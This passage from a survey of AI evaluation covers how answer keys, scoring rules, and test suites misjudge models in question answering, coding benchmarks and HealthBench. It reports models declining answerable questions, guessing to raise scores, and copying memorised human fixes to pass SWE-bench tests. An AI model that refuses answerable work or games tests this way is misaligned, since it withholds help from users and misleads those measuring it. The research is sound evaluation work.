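Factual questions should suit reference answers better than requests for advice or creative writing do, because many of them have a single right answer. But researchers have found that the usual comparison with the answer key in question-answering tests rejects many correct answers, and that a model gets zero for answering "I don't know", the same as for making something up.

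### Correct answers that exact matching rejects

Adlakha and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. A user asks where the band One Direction are from, and the reference answer is "London, England". A model that replies "One Direction are from London, England" scores zero on exact matching and 0.5 on F1, the word-overlap score used for SQuAD and DROP.

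To find out how often this happens, the researchers collected 1,200 answers from four models, which could consult Wikipedia passages containing the information they needed. Graduate students judged 961 of the answers correct. Exact matching accepted only 22 percent of those, along with one of the 239 wrong answers. The researchers also examined why 448 correct answers had an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 61 percent of cases, the model's answer contained more than the reference answer.

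Exact matching can also change which system looks best, because some systems answer more briefly than others. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared 12 systems on 301 items from Natural Questions. Ten were specialized systems that look up passages before answering. The other two were a later version of InstructGPT, given either the question alone or the question preceded by 64 example questions and answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted.

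| System | Exact matching | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT with examples rose from eleventh place to first. It led by only about eight questions, so a different sample of questions might have put another system first, but its rise from near the bottom is much too large to be chance. The examples raised its exact-matching score by 21 points but its score from human judges by only 4, so they probably taught it mostly to answer briefly.

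Not all the rejected answers were longer versions of the reference. For a question about Beijing's previous name, one system answered "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct, but the key listed "Peking" and omitted "Jicheng".

The size of the problem depends on the dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared human grading with a similar word-matching method for five systems. On Natural Questions, human grading raised one system's score by almost 20 points and reversed the order of the top two. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, no score changed by more than 5 points and the ranking stayed the same.

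### Better ways to compare an answer with the key

A simple remedy, which Adlakha and colleagues call recall, is to count how many of the reference's words appear in the answer, ignoring any extra words. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for exact matching and 0.67 for GPT-4 as a grader. On Natural Questions, a specialized system called FiD beat GPT-3.5 by 46.6 to 1.4 on exact matching, but GPT-3.5 led by 58.0 to 54.5 on recall. The researchers didn't have people grade FiD's answers, so this reversal depends on recall being accurate. Like other overlap scores, recall can be high even when an added "not" makes the answer wrong.

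In 2023, model graders too readily accepted wrong answers that were detailed. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT described Jack Nicholson's win at length, but he won in 1976. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 InstructGPT answers that people had rejected and that contained unsupported claims. As graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them and GPT-4 accepted 9. They concluded that nothing could yet replace human graders.

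Since then, even small models have become good at this comparison. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and told them to finish with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. A program searched for that phrase and compared what followed with the key. Both steps caused errors. Llama-3 70B got the format wrong on more than 60 percent of mathematics problems, which lowered its score by 29 points. Qwen-3 32B nearly always followed the format on multiple-choice tests, but errors in the comparison lowered its score by 23 points and its ranking by an average of almost 18 places. Gemma-3 4B lost no points on the same tests and rose six places as other models fell.

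The researchers replaced this program with a grader that has only 210 million parameters. They trained it on about a million examples. Each example contained a question, a reference answer and a model's answer that a larger model had labeled right or wrong. The table shows how often each method agreed with the larger model's labels on test questions.

| Test | Pattern matching | Small trained grader |
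|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6% | 92.5% |

The larger model's labels agreed with people's 97.5 percent of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gains on the first three tests are much bigger. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a useful skill, but they object to letting it distort a score meant to measure knowledge or mathematics.

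### Multiple choice and free answers

A multiple-choice test avoids most of these problems because the grader only has to check which option the model chose. But it changes the task, since the model only has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, not produce it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much the options give away. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new sets of options.

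| Test | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

If the model recognized the right option on some questions and guessed at random on the rest, its scores imply that it recognized about 34 percent of the right options on MMLU-Pro and 19 percent on MMLU. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make lucky guesses rarer, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a model are easier to tell from the right answer.

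These results show that a shortcut exists, but a model that can see the question may not use it. Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before it was fine-tuned to answer without the question.

In a proposed method called answer matching, the model sees the question without the options and answers in its own words. A second model then receives the question and the reference answer, and decides whether the first model's answer means the same thing. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

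They first tested the method on hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with that program and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Grading method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| True or false for each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
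| Qwen3 1.7B, matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85 percent of the disagreements for multiple choice, the tested model chose the right option but could not find the answer without seeing the options. Average accuracy can also mislead. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model could solve.

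People graded free-form answers from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, whose answers are often in words. The best of the models that compared answers with the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Judges without the reference did worse, and when DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's o4-mini was the judge, more than 80 percent of its errors came from accepting wrong answers. Shi and colleagues also found that references helped judges, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because their requests could be answered well in many ways.

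Answer matching also changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while one of the Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by over 20 percent and the best model got 60 percent, so a test that had looked almost solved became hard again. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options.

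The method needs questions that make sense without their options and have only one right answer. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half the questions to meet these conditions, and the ones they kept lean toward science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

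Even if a grader compares answers with the key perfectly, test designers must still decide how many points "I don't know" should earn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests get this wrong, and that this is one reason models still hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right about a date. If a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, a guess scores 0.3 points on average. Under this rule, guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

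Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. "I don't know" still earns zero. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of an answer is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model that estimates its chances of being right accurately does best by following the instruction. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the guess about the date has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

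| Confidence target t | Penalty | Value of an answer with a 30% chance | Value of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Some exams for people have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, shows how much the scoring rule can matter by comparing two of the firm's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table applies a one-point penalty to the models' results.

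| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With the same penalty, Gekhman and colleagues' model that had learned to say "I don't know" would score about 14 per 100 questions, compared with about −14 for the model that answered everything.

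Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair ones with problems such as factual errors, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

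The count somewhat overstates the problem. One of the nine, IFEval, tests whether models can write text that meets conditions such as containing no commas, and "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible response to that. Some benchmarks outside the ten, such as the bias test BBQ, also reward admitting ignorance.

### How much does scoring explain?

OpenAI says in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". On Kalai and colleagues' account, hallucinations begin when a model first learns to predict text, and scoring helps them survive later training. They prove a lower limit on the error rate of a model after this first stage, even if its training text contains no errors:

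error rate ≥ 2m − v/e − δ

To calculate m, we use a hypothetical list in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and m is the share of statements labelled wrongly. A question has v valid responses and e wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text.

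If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the others, so m is 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If answers to such questions in the training text are normally dates, the limit is 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99 percent minus δ. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it doesn't match its training text.

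Kalai and colleagues also show that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text is roughly the minimum error rate on facts of that kind. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. The theory builds on a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, that paper counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from, whether or not it is true. The 2025 version separates valid responses from errors and assumes that all the training text is valid.

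The claim about scoring has less direct support. The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, and developers plausibly choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores. But measuring how many hallucinations this causes would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. In the experiment they added to a revised version of the paper, the researchers only prompted models that were already trained.

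Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four leading models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple check against guessing. With the check, a model answers twice, compares its two answers and, if they are inconsistent, says it doesn't know. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

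| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

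The check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason not to use it. With a penalty, the check raises every model's score whether or not the question states the rule. The gains in the "No penalty, rule stated" column come from a different procedure. A model told to make its best guess has no reason to say it doesn't know, so the models chose the better of their two answers instead.

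Stating the rule also separates caution from ignorance. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6 percent. When the prompt said that only right answers counted, o4-mini hardly changed, at 20.2 percent, but GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8 percent, so it had been leaving unanswered some questions it could get right. Models are still poor at judging their own chances, though. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points and no check, all four leading models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

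### Objections and adoption

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to guess less when a test states a penalty for wrong answers, but still guess in ordinary conversations. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers, clarifying questions and biographies that mix true and false claims.

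A model can also learn to decline too often. Adlakha and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the passages they received didn't contain the answer. GPT-3.5 correctly declined 98 percent of the Natural Questions items when the passage was irrelevant, but it also declined 47 percent when the passage contained the answer. Llama-2 declined 58 percent when the passage contained the answer. A penalty for wrong answers discourages excessive declining only if "I don't know" earns less than a right answer and the model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

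Some tests and developers now report wrong answers separately. SimpleQA has a separate category for questions a model does not attempt, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as the most correct answers with the fewest incorrect ones. The AA-Omniscience benchmark has a hallucination rate as well as an accuracy score, according to the blog Live in the Future. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong one, which is the same as a confidence target of 0.5.

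Adoption is uneven, though. Kalai and colleagues cite, for example, Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which still used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its main score is still the share of right answers. The confidence measure doesn't count hallucinations, since a model that was always wrong would get a perfect result if it always gave its confidence as zero. The 2026 paper repeats the 2025 survey of ten benchmarks, which used leaderboards from June 2025, so it can't show whether any have changed their scoring since the researchers first made their case.

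## Software: code that passes the tests but would not be merged

A computer can run a program and check what it does, which it can't do with a translation or a summary, so most coding benchmarks use a set of tests as the reference answer. In 2026, several groups examined how well these tests predict whether programmers would accept the code, and found large errors in both directions.

### From matching text to running code

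Researchers used to score a model's code by how closely it matched a reference program, often with BLEU. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* why this is unreliable. One of their problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, which a model can do with `[i + 1 for i in l]`. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign makes the program wrong but leaves nearly all of its text the same, while `list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` gives the right result and looks quite different. When they computed BLEU scores for programs by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong ones often scored higher.

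"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems were written by hand because Codex had been trained on public code, which contained answers to many published exercises. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each.

A model can also try a problem several times, so Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If the model makes n attempts and c of them pass, then for that problem:

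pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance of picking only failures. With 3 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The higher figure is useful only to someone who has tests to identify a working program. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5 percent of the problems when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability, which requires no tests, the model solved 44.5 percent.

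### How SWE-bench takes tests from a project's history

HumanEval's problems take a few lines to solve, whereas much programming work consists of changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes such tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software.

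The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran these tests on the code before and after the human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the issue and the old code, which averages 438,000 lines, and writes a patch. The patch must pass the tests that came with the human fix and others that check whether the rest of the software still works.

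The human fix acts as a reference answer because its author usually wrote the tests to check that particular fix, even though the grader never compares the model's patch with it. The filtering confirms that the human fix passes and the old code fails, but it can't show whether other good fixes would pass or bad ones would fail.

Claude 2 had the best score in the 2023 paper, 1.96 percent. Jimenez and colleagues warned that tests alone were not enough to judge models' code, because it was often less thorough, efficient and readable than people's. In a small sample they read closely, the models solved the exact problem with little regard for the project's style, while many human fixes also improved the surrounding code.

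OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. AI companies soon routinely reported scores on the subset when announcing models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent.

### What maintainers accept

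A score of 60 percent does not necessarily mean that a model can resolve 60 percent of the issues in real projects. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this by having four maintainers review 296 AI patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified and say whether they would merge them. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one was from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one was from pytest, which runs tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

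The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from a model. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Real projects often require tests, but METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones because nobody had told the models to write any.

Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR treats this as the rate a fully acceptable set of patches would get, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34 percent of the issues, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent. The test scores don't change, because every human patch passes its tests.

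After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of the issues and had a patch accepted on about 23 percent, or roughly a third after the adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. The 34 percent would be adjusted to 62 percent if the true rate were 55 percent, and to 42 percent if it were 81 percent. Even at a true rate of 55 percent, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

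Some rejected patches passed every test but failed to fix the issue or broke other parts of the software. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

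A clumsy patch that works is a false positive if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can do a programmer's job, because somebody still has to rewrite the patch. If the benchmark is only supposed to measure whether code behaves correctly, the patch should pass. The benchmark FrontierCode tries to include the maintainer's standard in its grading.

The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so this variation may reflect the reviewers as much as the code. METR found weaker evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. That difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released.

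METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length by estimating how long a person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would merge the code. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks.

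The most important limit is that the models had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch, and many of the rejected AI patches might have needed only one round of this. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The setting was also artificial because the issues were old, and reviewers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognized some human patches. Newer models might also do better. METR draws the narrower conclusion that a test score can make a model seem more useful than it is. It says this makes the result of its earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, slightly less surprising.

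### Good fixes that fail and bad ones that pass

METR counted any patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they found a good patch for only one issue. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes.

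OpenAI looked at the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, a solution could pass the tests only if it matched details of the human fix that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function takes. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One human patch for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

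The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16 percent of SWE-bench Verified, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. METR's low figure is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's, because a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair, and because METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random.

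Unfair tests become a bigger problem when a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or details of the task's text almost word for word. One task for the web framework Django requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. A model that remembers the human fix can therefore pass a test that an equally good programmer who had never seen the fix would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

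SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that require larger changes, and its makers added written requirements to give models the details that the tests check. The best models' score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

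The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. It sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details that the instructions don't give | False negative |
| Underspecified instructions | They leave out something that the tests check | False negative |
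| Misleading instructions | They point to behavior that the tests reject | False negative |
| Low-coverage tests | They don't fully check the requested feature | False positive |

In one task with misleading instructions, the examples show a line of text that begins with one space, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails. False positives were harder to agree on. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher named it in 4.1 percent.

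Sound tasks alone can't explain the best score. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. That is more than the 4.1 percent with low-coverage tests, and the engineers' figures lead to the same conclusion. So the model must have passed some other broken tasks by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because models were copying the human fix from the project's stored history.

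OpenAI's own models compete on SWE-Bench Pro, so it is not a neutral judge of the test. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months earlier, and the examples in its audit are easy to check. The audit may have missed broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

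### When faulty tests train the model

Developers also use tests like these as rewards in reinforcement learning, so errors in the tests can affect what a model learns. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two AI models examined each requirement in the tests. If either flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected that fix.

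Of 2,001 tasks, 55 percent had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. On the tasks that remained after the audit, 26.1 percent of the patches that passed were wrong. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if they could show by running it that it broke something that had worked before, so they did not count patches that were merely incomplete. These verdicts depend partly on the AI models' judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed in 33 of 45 cases that the test's requirement was unfair.

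In one faulty task, the model must add a warning for programmers who use a feature due for removal. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the tests require the exact sentence from the human fix. The training method samples eight attempts at each task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In one group of eight attempts at this task, all added a warning. Two happened to use the required sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. The model was rewarded for matching a reference text, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

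Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 percent of those the model never solved were faulty, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. But the never-solved tasks do little harm to training, because when all eight attempts fail, none scores above average and the model learns nothing. The faulty tasks it sometimes solves affect training, and a filter based on success rates keeps them.

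Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on several sets of 512 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
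| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with tests added to catch wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points, although individual runs overlapped. Adding tests to catch false positives made no detectable difference. These tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches. The benchmarks themselves also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to avoid such patches would not score higher for it.

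### The same tasks with realistic requests

Even fair tests can give a misleading score if the model receives better instructions than users normally write. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 opening requests that programmers typed to coding agents. In 88 percent of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with incidental details such as a link. Only 7 percent of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. Among bug reports, 73.5 percent of those in the benchmarks described the expected behavior, compared with 5.4 percent of those from users.

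To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. GPT-5.4 sorted each sentence of a task by the kind of information it contained, such as the problem, the desired behavior or the steps that reproduce a bug. It then reworded the text as a casual command, without changing code or error messages. To match what users write, the researchers kept only the problem statement in about three quarters of the tasks and included incidental details in the rest. One rewritten request is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The benchmark has 381 tasks and keeps the original human fixes and tests.

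All seven models tested did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The first two columns of scores show the percentage of tasks solved, and the last two show the change in points for each kind of task.

| Model | Original text | Realistic request | Bug fixes | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
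| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. A buyer who relied on the original ranking might have paid more for no measurable benefit. But the differences among these middle models are small, and the top and bottom of the ranking did not change.

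Using four of the models, the researchers then added and removed one kind of information at a time. The casual style had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behavior lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, while removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the system details made almost no difference. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points. A user can therefore help a coding agent more by saying what should happen than by writing a longer report.

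Some of the drop may come from the tests, which still check details that the shorter request leaves out, including some of the requirements that SWE-Bench Pro's makers had added to make its tests fair. A patch could therefore satisfy the person who wrote the request but fail the tests. Conversely, when Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to faulty tasks, their model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. To find out how much of RealSWE's drop reflects less useful code, someone would have to review the failed patches the way METR's maintainers did.

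The models also had to work from a single message, whereas a coding agent in normal use can ask what the user wants before it starts. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring details that a short request omits.

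## Expert-written rubrics: HealthBench and FrontierCode

METR's maintainers had to read every patch themselves, and they would have to do so again for the next model. A rubric records experts' judgement in advance, so a model judge can apply it to any number of outputs. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of rubrics for answers about health. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, whose rubrics describe what a project's maintainers would merge.

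### How HealthBench adds up points

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure is still dropping despite treatment with clotting factor. The model's answer discusses fluids and more clotting factor but includes no advice to call for help.

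| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No |

The answer gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call for help would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, scoring 17/25, or 0.68. The rubric gives that sentence more weight than both treatments together, whereas BLEU and ROUGE weight every matching word equally.

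Evaluators handle negative HealthBench scores differently. The public version documented in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* keeps them for individual answers and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues describe raising each negative score to zero before averaging. If the answer above, which scored -0.12, is averaged with one that scored 0.60, the first method gives 0.24 and the second gives 0.30, so the second reduces the penalty for the dangerous answer. Ravichandran and colleagues report that DR. INFO, their own company's medical assistant, scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with OpenAI's published 0.46 for GPT-5. Raising negative scores to zero may account for some of that lead.

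### Where the conversations came from

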